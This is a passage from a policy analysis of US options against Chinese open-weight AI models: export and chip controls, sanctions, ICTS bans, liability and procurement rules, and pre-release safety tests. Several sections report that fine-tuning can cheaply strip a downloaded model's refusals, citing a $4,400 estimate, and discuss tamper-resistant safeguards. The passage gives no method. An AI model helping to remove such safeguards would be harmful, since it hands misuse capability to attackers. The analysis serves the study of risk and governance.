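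The comparison with Chinese telecoms equipment works less well for the model itself. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, writes that a downloaded file of weights is "genuinely unlike a Huawei switch", because its owner can copy it and keep it forever without the supplier's help. A model is also much easier to replace. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove the telecoms equipment, the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished six years later. A company can replace a model without removing any physical equipment, and DoorDash's worst case for doing so was six months.

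The chairmen reply that AI is the harder case, because a radio stays where someone installed it while a model can be copied, renamed and built into other products. They are right that models are harder to find, but the $5 billion went to removing and replacing equipment, which should usually be cheaper to do with models. The better lesson from Huawei may be to start keeping good records of where models are used early on.

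Spying is a poor basis for the comparison on both sides. Sharma notes that even for Huawei, there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using a back door in its equipment for espionage. Those who distrusted Huawei would say that removing the equipment prevented such spying, and that nobody should wait for proof, but the precedent still can't show that Chinese suppliers plant back doors.

Sharma thinks Huawei's real power came from being a supplier that customers had to keep returning to. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national phone network. Ethiopia got its network, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But the country lost so much bargaining power that it later split a follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

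A government could get into the same position with AI if it bought the chips, data centres and training from China along with the model. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. DeepSeek has released a model in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day it came out. If models and chips develop together, a government that drops one supplier might eventually have to drop the other.

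That hasn't happened yet. According to Sharma, moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and developers in Southeast Asia build on both American and Chinese models so that they can switch. Airbnb and DoorDash are in a stronger position than Ethiopia was because they run the models in the United States, owe the developers nothing, and can change models without rebuilding a network.

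## Measures aimed at the developer

If the danger lies in a developer's ties to the Chinese state, the natural response is to act against the developer. American law offers several ways to do this, either by denying the company chips, money or other resources or by keeping its models from American customers.

| Measure | What it restricts | Danger it mainly reduces | Position in early December 2026 |
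|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Advanced chips, and now rented computing power, going to Chinese companies | State-capability risk | New rule on remote access in force since 19 November |
| Distillation penalties | Covert, bulk copying of American models | State-capability risk | Threatened, with a bill in the House |
| Entity List | Exports to a named company | State-capability risk | Z.ai listed, DeepSeek approved for listing but held back |
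| Financial sanctions | Nearly all dealings with a named company | State-capability and supplier risk | Threatened in July |
| ICTS rules | American purchase, hosting or use of a foreign adversary's technology | Supplier risk | Drafted for Chinese models in 2025, then shelved |
| Liability for hosts | American companies that offer Chinese models | Supplier risk | Considered in 2025, then shelved |
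| Procurement bans | Government agencies and their contractors | Supplier risk | Partial, and the House chairmen want more |

The third column does not include publication risk. A criminal who has downloaded the weights needs nothing more from the developer and won't obey an American rule. Measures aimed at the developer can reduce this risk only indirectly, by weakening or delaying the next Chinese model.

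### Chips and investment

The US government has acted most firmly on chips. Under export law, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send a product to a particular country. The requirement also applies to resale from abroad, so a trader in Singapore needs a licence to resell an American chip to Shanghai.

Chinese developers could still rent advanced chips that they couldn't buy, because a company in Beijing that uses chips in a Malaysian data centre hasn't imported them. The gap widened in May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide controls from the last days of the Biden administration. About a year later, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the department said it would require licences for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever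 they operated. Those companies could still rent chips abroad. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of using computing clusters in Thailand.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to rented computing power by controlling chip exports, since export law covers goods more clearly than services. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced American chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their end users, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American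 AI* (2026) reports. Giving operators this duty makes sense because they can see which accounts log in, but an account may belong to a reseller. The US security agencies say that Chinese developers hid behind resellers to reach American models, and those developers could try to rent chips in the same way.

Enforcement can be slow. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. ABC News reports that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. According to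 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), Commerce issued the rule on renting computing power, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

Chip controls are the main tool against state-capability risk for anyone who thinks chips determine which country leads in AI. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that they can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. Chip controls don't reduce the risk to an insurer from a model it already runs. They may slightly increase publication risk, since a shortage of chips is one reason Chinese companies publish their weights.

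Congress has also tried to keep American money out of Chinese AI. A law of December 2025 widened the government's power to block or monitor investments abroad, and on 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed rules to implement it. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would require Americans to report some investments in sensitive technology and bar them from making others. The public can comment until 7 December. According to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026), the rules would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude stock purchases. An American fund might therefore have to report or abandon a private investment in Moonshot, but could still buy Z.ai's shares in Hong Kong. American money may not matter much if DeepSeek can raise what it needs from Chinese companies.

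### Penalties for distillation

According to Axios, the White House distinguishes small or authorised distillation projects from those that use fraudulent accounts, evade detection or break an American company's terms.

The victims have few good remedies of their own. Anthropic can close accounts and sue for breach of its terms, but it would struggle to collect damages in Beijing. American copyright law doesn't protect machine-written text that has no human author, and a model's answers are hard to claim as trade secrets when any customer can buy them. So officials have threatened sanctions and Entity List designations instead. Representative Bill Huizenga has introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would punish foreign companies that extract abilities from American models, according to Pixelmind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*.

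A penalty for distillation has an advantage over most measures aimed at Chinese developers, which apply because of a company's nationality. Moonshot could avoid the penalty by stopping distillation, so it has a reason to behave better. The penalty also gives allied governments a principle they can share.

Its effect on Chinese capability is less certain. Uren quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who doubted that K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation", although OpenAI is among the companies that distillation harms. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, also thinks people overstate distillation's importance. Chinese developers can buy good training data legally, which a rule against fraud would not stop. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites a Forbes estimate that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year selling such data to Chinese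 laboratories.

Penalties for distillation wouldn't make existing models safer either. K3's weights would stay public even if the Treasury proved every accusation against Moonshot.

### The Entity List

Listing a company restricts what people can send to it. Exporting an item covered by American export rules to a listed company requires a licence, which the Commerce Department usually refuses. The list's rules don't stop an American from downloading a file that a listed company has published, because the file is coming from the company.

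Americans can apparently still download a listed Chinese laboratory's models without a licence, although Axios wrote that listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access" without one. Z.ai was already on the Commerce Department's list when CAISI, which is part of that department, downloaded and tested GLM-5.2. A listing may still frighten people. A bank's lawyers might tell it to avoid Z.ai's models altogether, and an American engineer could need a licence to send Z.ai unpublished code to help fix a fault.

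The list therefore works mainly against state-capability risk, by denying the company American chips, software and equipment. It adds little for advanced chips, which already need a licence for export to any Chinese company. Since its listing, Z.ai has released GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and sold shares to the public. The company might have grown faster without the listing, but it still approached the frontier.

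Companies can also get round a listing through subsidiaries. The Commerce Department tried to prevent this with a rule that extended the list to any company at least half owned by listed ones, but the United States suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of an agreement with China, according to Paul Weiss' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule*.

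Relations with China have also held back DeepSeek's listing. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the list. Such approval normally comes just before a listing, but Reuters' *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported in June 2026 that the administration had held off to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. If officials believed this, they decided that a trade truce was worth more than what the listing would achieve. That may have been reasonable, given how little Z.ai's listing achieved.

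### Financial sanctions

The Treasury's sanctions go much further. When the Treasury blocks a company, Americans must freeze any of the company's property they hold, and they can't pay it, sell to it or receive goods or services from it. Many foreign banks also avoid blocked companies, because the banks need access to dollars.

Sanctions on the developer would affect American users of Moonshot's K3 more than users of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, because K3's licence is more restrictive. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, big American cloud companies could no longer sign the separate agreement that K3's licence requires of them, so they would have to drop the model. If the Treasury blocked Z.ai, a cloud company could argue that it had no dealings with the developer to break off, because anyone may already use GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence.

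Sanctions could reduce state-capability risk by making it harder for a developer to buy equipment and raise money abroad. They would reduce supplier risk by ending Americans' use of the developer's hosted service. But sanctions on a company like Alibaba would also affect its merchants, customers and shareholders around the world. Bessent threatened sanctions in July, but by early December the administration had apparently imposed none on the best-known developers.

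### Two models for a ban

The most direct way to keep Chinese models out of American companies is to use the Commerce Department's powers over information and communications technology and services (ICTS). An executive order Trump signed in 2019 lets the department block Americans from buying, importing, installing or using technology that poses an undue risk and comes from companies under a foreign adversary's control. In Just Security, Remler suggests two precedents.

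In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. It reasoned that Russian law compelled Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and that antivirus software has deep access to a customer's computer. It concluded that the risk was unacceptable however good the product was. Remler would apply the same approach to particular AI developers, such as Moonshot, based on their ties to Chinese security services.

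The reasoning fits Moonshot's hosted service well but downloaded weights poorly. Antivirus software needs constant updates, so the Kaspersky ban could make existing copies useless by cutting off updates, and the department didn't have to punish people who kept using them. K3 needs no updates, so a similar ban would leave downloaded copies working. The reasoning is also very broad, because China's intelligence law applies to every Chinese company. If a legal duty to help Chinese intelligence is enough to justify a ban, officials could ban every Chinese model without showing that its developer had ever had contact with an intelligence officer.

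The other precedent, a January 2025 rule, covers a category of technology instead of a company. It bans certain software and hardware that connect cars to outside networks or let them drive themselves, if the supplier is under Chinese or Russian control. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030, which gives carmakers time to find other suppliers. A similar rule for AI might cover highly capable Chinese models in power stations and hospitals but not in customer service. Remler wants these limits to be based on test results, because a ban without published evidence "looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments".

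A category rule is fairer than a list of names and harder to evade by setting up a new company, but officials would have to decide what counts as Chinese. No test measures how much of an original model remains in its descendants, so it is hard to say when a model built on a Chinese one, such as Cursor's Composer 2 or Harvey's Tenet, stops being Chinese. Officials would also have to decide whether to exempt model weights. The car rule exempts most open-source software, which it defines as software with readable source code that anyone can use and change, but model weights aren't readable in that sense.

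### Hosts and government buyers

The administration also considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. A host can test a model more easily than its customers can, but nobody can guarantee that a model with trillions of weights is secure, so a careful host would stop offering it. Customers who could afford the machines would then run their own copies, with no host to monitor for abuse. Others might turn to hosts abroad or to the developer's own service in China, and those who chose the developer's service would face more supplier risk than before.

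Governments have more freedom over what they buy. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's equipment and from contracting with companies that relied on it. Its step on AI was smaller. The defence law of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. Earlier that year, the House Select Committee on China had recommended barring all federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*.

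A procurement ban reduces supplier risk where it may be worst, without requiring the government to decide what private companies may read or run. It can also affect contractors' private work. Remler points to a government guide to protecting sensitive information that began as voluntary advice and later became a condition of defence contracts. Rules on AI models could also become contract conditions, and a contractor that used Cursor for both government and private clients might drop Chinese models for both. The ban does not stop foreign armies or criminals from using the models, and agencies can comply only if suppliers know which models their products contain.

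Other governments have mostly set narrower limits. Australia treated the supplier itself as the problem and ordered its agencies in February 2025 to remove DeepSeek's apps and web services from official devices, but left private users alone. South Korea's privacy regulator objected to how the app handled personal data. It had DeepSeek suspend new downloads that month, then allowed them again in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms. Neither country stopped companies from running the weights themselves.

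### What the law protects

American export rules do not cover software and technology that the owner has published without restricting further distribution. The AI Diffusion Rule likewise exempted open weights, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains, but placed the weights of the most powerful closed models under a new control (4E091, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*). The Commerce Department could narrow the exclusion, as it has done for some encryption software. But export law governs what leaves the country, so the change would burden Meta and OpenAI when they publish models and would not keep GLM-5.3 out. According to a Just Security article, developers would also have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open release. The article adds that export controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

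In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner, even one living in the United States, could use its closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*). The order had an immediate effect because one American company controlled every copy of the weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models at the right "chokepoints", and chips are the obvious one.

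A ban under the ICTS powers and most financial sanctions would both rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict foreign trade in an emergency. Both would face the same obstacle, because since 1988 the act has barred presidents from using it to regulate trade in "information or informational materials", even indirectly. When the first Trump administration tried to ban TikTok under the act in 2020, two federal judges blocked the main restrictions, partly for this reason.

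It isn't clear that model weights are informational materials. The government would probably argue that they are a tool because, unlike a film or a book, they can be used to hack a bank. Users would reply that the weights are a published file and that much of their output is text. The Treasury's sanctions rules generally limit the exemption to material that already exists in finished form. That would favour a file anyone can download over a service that writes new answers for each customer, so it would be easier for officials to ban Moonshot's service than K3's weights.

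Users could also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A developer in Beijing has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive foreign ideas. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. Appeals courts have treated computer source code as speech, but those rulings may not extend to weights, because programmers write source code for one another to read and nobody reads weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless.

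Courts would consider the reason for a ban. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, mainly because the app collected data on about 170 million Americans that the Chinese government could obtain. That reasoning would support a ban on Moonshot's service, but not on a model running in Virginia, which sends Moonshot no data. A ban based on Communist Party talking points in the model's answers would be the hardest kind to defend, because it would target the model for the views it expresses. Officials would have a stronger case if they showed that a model writes unsafe code and barred it from power stations.

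Congress can avoid the limits on emergency powers by passing a statute, as it did with TikTok, though the statute would still have to survive a free-speech challenge.

### Why the restrictions stalled

Axios reported that the officials who put innovation first blocked four measures against Chinese models in 2025: listing several developers, making hosts liable, writing an ICTS rule for open-source models, and having the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office publish a warning. By July 2026 some of these officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and K3 had strengthened the position of the officials who wanted restrictions. Uren thought at the time that the administration "seems certain" to add Chinese companies to the Entity List. A source close to the administration told Axios that the leading American laboratories or their allies proposed banning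 open-source models every three to five months.

The administration backed off again after the industry objected, and in August it finished a framework for reviewing powerful closed models before release. Companies take part voluntarily, and the framework explicitly does not restrict open models once they are public, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", and that officials were still negotiating limits on Chinese models separately. The security agencies' warning in September covered distillation, not the risks of using the models.

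Two concerns have blocked action. Advocates of innovation don't want to take cheap models away from American businesses, and those who manage relations with Beijing don't want to upset a trade truce. The truce helps explain why DeepSeek isn't on the Entity List, but the need for cheap models better explains the lack of an ICTS rule. That need would weaken if good American open-weight models appeared. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill to promote such models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

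The House chairmen's report of November takes a similar approach. The House Homeland Security Committee's table of contents groups its twelve recommendations under five headings: build an American alternative, know what is running, share information about threats, impose costs on illicit extraction, and set durable rules with allies. Bot Mutiny reports that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

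None of the recommendations that the press has described would stop Airbnb from using Qwen. That is surprising, since the foreword compares Qwen and its rivals to Huawei's equipment, but it fits the evidence better than a general ban would. The chairmen would protect the government and the power grid, where a compromised supplier could do the most damage, and would try to give everyone else better alternatives to buy. The bill of materials may be the most useful idea, because no rule about a model's origin can be applied unless the origin is known. But it relies on vendors to be honest, and an American company that hides a Kimi model in its product to avoid embarrassment might also leave the model off the list.

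### If American firms could not use GLM-5.3

Suppose the Commerce Department used its ICTS powers to bar American companies from using, hosting or distributing GLM-5.3, and the courts allowed it.

Such measures would have little effect on a ransomware gang in another country. Hugging Face, an American company, would have to remove the model file, but the gang could get it from a Chinese website or from anyone who already had a copy. The gang would lose the use of American hosts, though some of them might have caught it anyway. It could still remove the model's safeguards. Bot Mutiny reports, citing the House committees, that an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

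The gang might even benefit if its victims lost a tool. When Hugging Face investigated its July breach, closed models' safeguards blocked the attack data. Uren quotes the company's estimate that GLM-5.2 then helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Under the ban, an American company in the same position couldn't use GLM-5.3 for this work.

The ban would change nothing for the Chinese military in the short run, because its units could still download the model or ask Z.ai for it. Over time, Z.ai might lose some American customers for its hosted service, but Americans who run the weights themselves don't have to pay it anything. Z.ai would also lose whatever it learns from American engineers who improve its models. These losses would be small compared with the effect of a chip shortage.

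A ban would mainly hurt American start-ups that had built products on GLM-5.3. They might need months to replace the model if they had built it deeply into their products, as DoorDash expects for one of its own. If the ban covered GLM-5.3 alone, they could switch to Kimi K3, but they would face much the same supplier risk as before. If it covered all Chinese models, they would have far fewer options, because most capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. At July prices, output from Claude Fable 5 cost about eleven times as much as output from Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Some start-ups might manage with a cheaper American model, but those with thin margins could close. The ban would also protect the start-ups and their customers from any hidden behaviour in GLM-5.3. This protection would matter more to a company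 that writes software for hospitals than to one that summarises restaurant reviews.

The effect on a university researcher would depend on the rule's wording. A rule for companies might not cover a university, but it would still remove the American hosts and the download page that researchers use. To run the model without a host, the researcher would need to store its 320 billion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of four 80-gigabyte data-centre chips, leaving no room for the computation itself. A rule for everyone in the United States would make studying the model illegal unless it exempted research. It would also need to exempt security companies, since CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek's weights itself to find out when R1 writes unsafe code. Without those exemptions, Americans would have to rely on foreign laboratories or their own government to learn what the model can do, while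 criminals could still download it.

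## Measures aimed at the model and its release

Barring American companies from using GLM-5.3 would not stop a ransomware gang from using its copy. If publishing the weights creates the danger, a government has to act before the developer publishes them, and it has the same reason to act whether the developer is in Texas or Beijing. The usual proposal is a safety test that a capable model must pass before its developer may release it.

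### How a pre-release test works

If a company wanted to publish a new model, the regulator would first have to decide whether it needs a test, because most models don't. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models, and that even among the ten most popular, some were about 400 times larger than others.

Rules for AI models often apply only above a certain number of training calculations. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer can work out this number before training starts, so it knows early whether the rules will apply. But the number is only a rough guide to danger. A model trained with an eighth as many calculations would be exempt, although distillation could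 give it abilities that normally take much more training. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, yet they would need to lower it if better methods keep reducing the computing that a dangerous model needs.

The regulator could instead set a threshold based on capability. The White House's review framework of August 2026 covers models with "state-of-the-art" hacking skills. This threshold rises as the best models improve, so a model that needed a review this year could be exempt next year though it is no less dangerous. A fixed threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known virus, fits the danger better, but as models improve, more and more ordinary developers will have models that meet it.

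If the Texas model is covered, testers check whether it gives particular kinds of dangerous help, usually with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. Zhang (2026) describes three main methods in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. In an automated assessment, a program gives the model a large set of tasks and scores the answers. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with the model and another without it, and the testers compare how far each group gets. An uplift trial comes closest to measuring what an attacker would gain, but it is slow and expensive.

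The results mean little unless someone has decided beforehand what would count as too dangerous. Many large developers do this through "if-then" commitments, which require a certain safeguard if a model reaches a certain level in biology, for example. At a lower level, the company might offer the model only to verified customers, and at a higher one it might not release the model publicly, as happened with Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills. Zhang warns that nobody knows whether companies would keep these commitments under commercial pressure.

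Who decides whether to release a model matters a great deal. OpenAI decided for itself when it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Zhang reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge in biology, and that the leading models on this test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological risks, and the company went ahead. That may have been reasonable, since other published models did about as well, but OpenAI was judging a release it wanted to make.

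OpenAI has since proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that under this plan CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. If the result then turned out to be bad, the developer of a closed model could still withdraw it, but if the company in Texas had already published its weights, it would be too late to act.

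### Why published weights need a stricter test

Customers use a closed model with its safeguards on, so it makes sense to test it with them on as well as off. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The House committees estimated that stripping most of a model's refusals would cost $4,400, so a test that left the refusals in place would measure a protection that an attacker could largely remove for that amount.

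In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) therefore want testers to tamper with open-weight models as an attacker would, including by training them to be better at harmful tasks. Testers have to decide how much effort to assume an attacker will make. Zhang suggests describing the attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that a student couldn't turn into a weapon in a week might still be useful to a well-funded team with a year.

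Mistakes also cost more when nobody can withdraw the model. In the following example the numbers are invented. Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability in 5% of the models that have one. The developer of a closed model notices the misuse and withdraws the model after a month, while a published model stays dangerous for 24 months, until defences catch up. The average exposure for each dangerous model is then

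closed: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 months

published: 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 months

To bring the published model down to 0.05 months, the test could miss only about 0.2% of dangerous models instead of 5%.

No existing test is that reliable. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Since testers can't make the test 24 times more accurate, the practical alternative is to leave a larger margin by stopping publication at a lower level of model ability.

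Z.ai staff reached the same conclusion in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which they wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy. The framework says developers should set the triggers for further safety measures "more conservatively" for open-weight models, because the usual controls disappear on release. It also notes that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data, so the safety margin has to cover careless users as well as malicious ones.

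The same reasoning explains why small models can be exempt. If a model couldn't help an attacker even after determined tampering, losing control of it does little harm. In Anthropic's July post, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Tse and colleagues likewise limit their framework to models at or near the frontier. But it is hard to tell which small models are harmless, because one trained intensively for a single task, such as finding security flaws, may be better at it than a much larger general model.

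### Protections that survive publication

A developer that fails the test could try to make the model safer and take the test again. The protection has to be part of the model, because filters on a server don't come with the weights, and it has to withstand further training.

The best results so far come from removing dangerous material from the training data. A model trained without detailed virology is harder to turn into an assistant for making viruses than one trained on it and then trained to refuse. Casper and colleagues report that filtering can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. In one project, it took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. But a filter that OpenAI's researchers tried on gpt-oss was ineffective, and developers publish so little about their methods that it is hard to say why.

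Filtering training data seems to work when developers remove a whole scientific field, but seems much less effective at instilling general behaviors such as refusing harmful requests. It also suits biology better than hacking, the kind of misuse for which there is already evidence. Few customers would miss advanced virology, but a model that knew nothing about security flaws would be a poor programmer.

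Developers can also use further training to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model or make it resist later changes. Neither method is dependable, because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make this "sufficiently onerous". Even so, a criminal might give up if tampering cost $1 million instead of $4,400, although an intelligence agency would not.

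Amodei has also mentioned research on "modular" training by Anthropic and another company, AE Studio. The idea is to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the model, so that the developer can publish the rest and keep that part for trusted users. This could give defenders a skill without giving it to everyone. Amodei fairly describes such methods as promising.

A much simpler protection is to leave out the training that teaches a model to find security flaws. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to do this and then published the result. It could have given that version to its security partners and published one without the extra training.

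### What the rules and proposals cover

Someone who thinks the danger lies in releasing the weights would want a rule that is stricter for open-weight models and applies to developers in every country. None of the main American proposals clearly does both.

| Rule or proposal | Position in early December 2026 | Does it treat open weights differently? | Does it cover foreign developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
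| White House framework | Voluntary, completed in August | Yes, it exempts them | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | House bill, since revised | Slightly, because publishing the weights calls for a new risk assessment | On paper, if they do business with Americans |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, introduced on 3 December | No separate rule reported | Hard to enforce abroad |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | No separate rule reported | Hard to enforce abroad |
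| EU AI Act | Law | Yes, with fewer duties for most open models but not for the most capable | Yes, if they offer the model in the EU |
| Tiered release | Proposal | Yes, openness depends on evidence of safety | Only if other countries adopt it |

The White House has done the opposite of what this diagnosis recommends. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework asks only the makers of closed American models to submit them for review. Open-weight models, which most need a strict test, are therefore exempt. The exemption mattered little in August because American open-weight models were well behind the frontier in hacking, but it would matter if the government's efforts to promote better ones succeeded. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of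 a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

Outsiders also cannot check how the framework works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration still had not published it. In August, five Democratic senators had complained about "opaque" standards for judging a model's risk to national security, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026).

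The July text of the FRONTIER Act treats publication as a separate step. It lists releasing a model's weights among the "substantial modifications" that require an assessment of catastrophic risk, so a company that had only sold access to a model would have to assess that risk before publishing it. The bill also seems to stop developers from justifying each release by pointing to an earlier one. A developer can disregard information that people could find elsewhere, but other general-purpose AI models don't count as "elsewhere", so Moonshot could not defend a release by pointing out that GLM-5.3 already gives the same information.

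However, the bill's heaviest duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending. A developer would need ongoing safety assessments by an independent organisation only if, over three years, it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Z.ai's revenue is a small fraction of the $5 billion threshold, so it would escape this duty even though GLM-5.3 almost matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Exempting poorer companies makes sense for closed models, since few people use a small company's service, but less sense for published models, which can spread at no expense to the developer.

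Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two stronger proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who tests the models. FRONTIER and MONITOR would use independent organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. MONITOR, which Senator Adam Schiff announced in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require approval before any advanced model was released. FRONTIER is the mildest and would set no binding federal safety standards.

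The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of these measures. Its sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This rule is simple enough to apply to a closed model, but for an open-weight model, a court would have to decide whether a developer such as Meta should pay for harm the model caused after someone else retrained it.

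Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim considers its biggest problem. If open-weight models stay only months behind closed ones, anyone will be able to download models better than today's best closed ones long before the law's main provisions apply. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but they couldn't be used to recover weights that people had already downloaded.

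Of these rules, only the EU AI Act already binds developers. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The act exempts most open-weight models from some paperwork, but not those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's limit. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that it stresses safeguards before release and clear warnings to users, because developers can't monitor open-weight models afterwards.

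Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and order them to withdraw a model from the market. That gives Z.ai a reason to comply if it wants European customers. A withdrawal would stop European companies from offering GLM-5.3, but the Commission, like every other regulator, could not remove the copies people already have.

Özcan and colleagues want developers to open models in stages as evidence of safety builds up. The company in Texas might first let selected researchers use its model, then sell access to it, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming had happened. Each stage except the last is reversible. The approach delays the release, which may be why Z.ai allowed only two weeks for GLM-5.3. It also depends on other developers waiting.

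### When Washington withdrew a closed model

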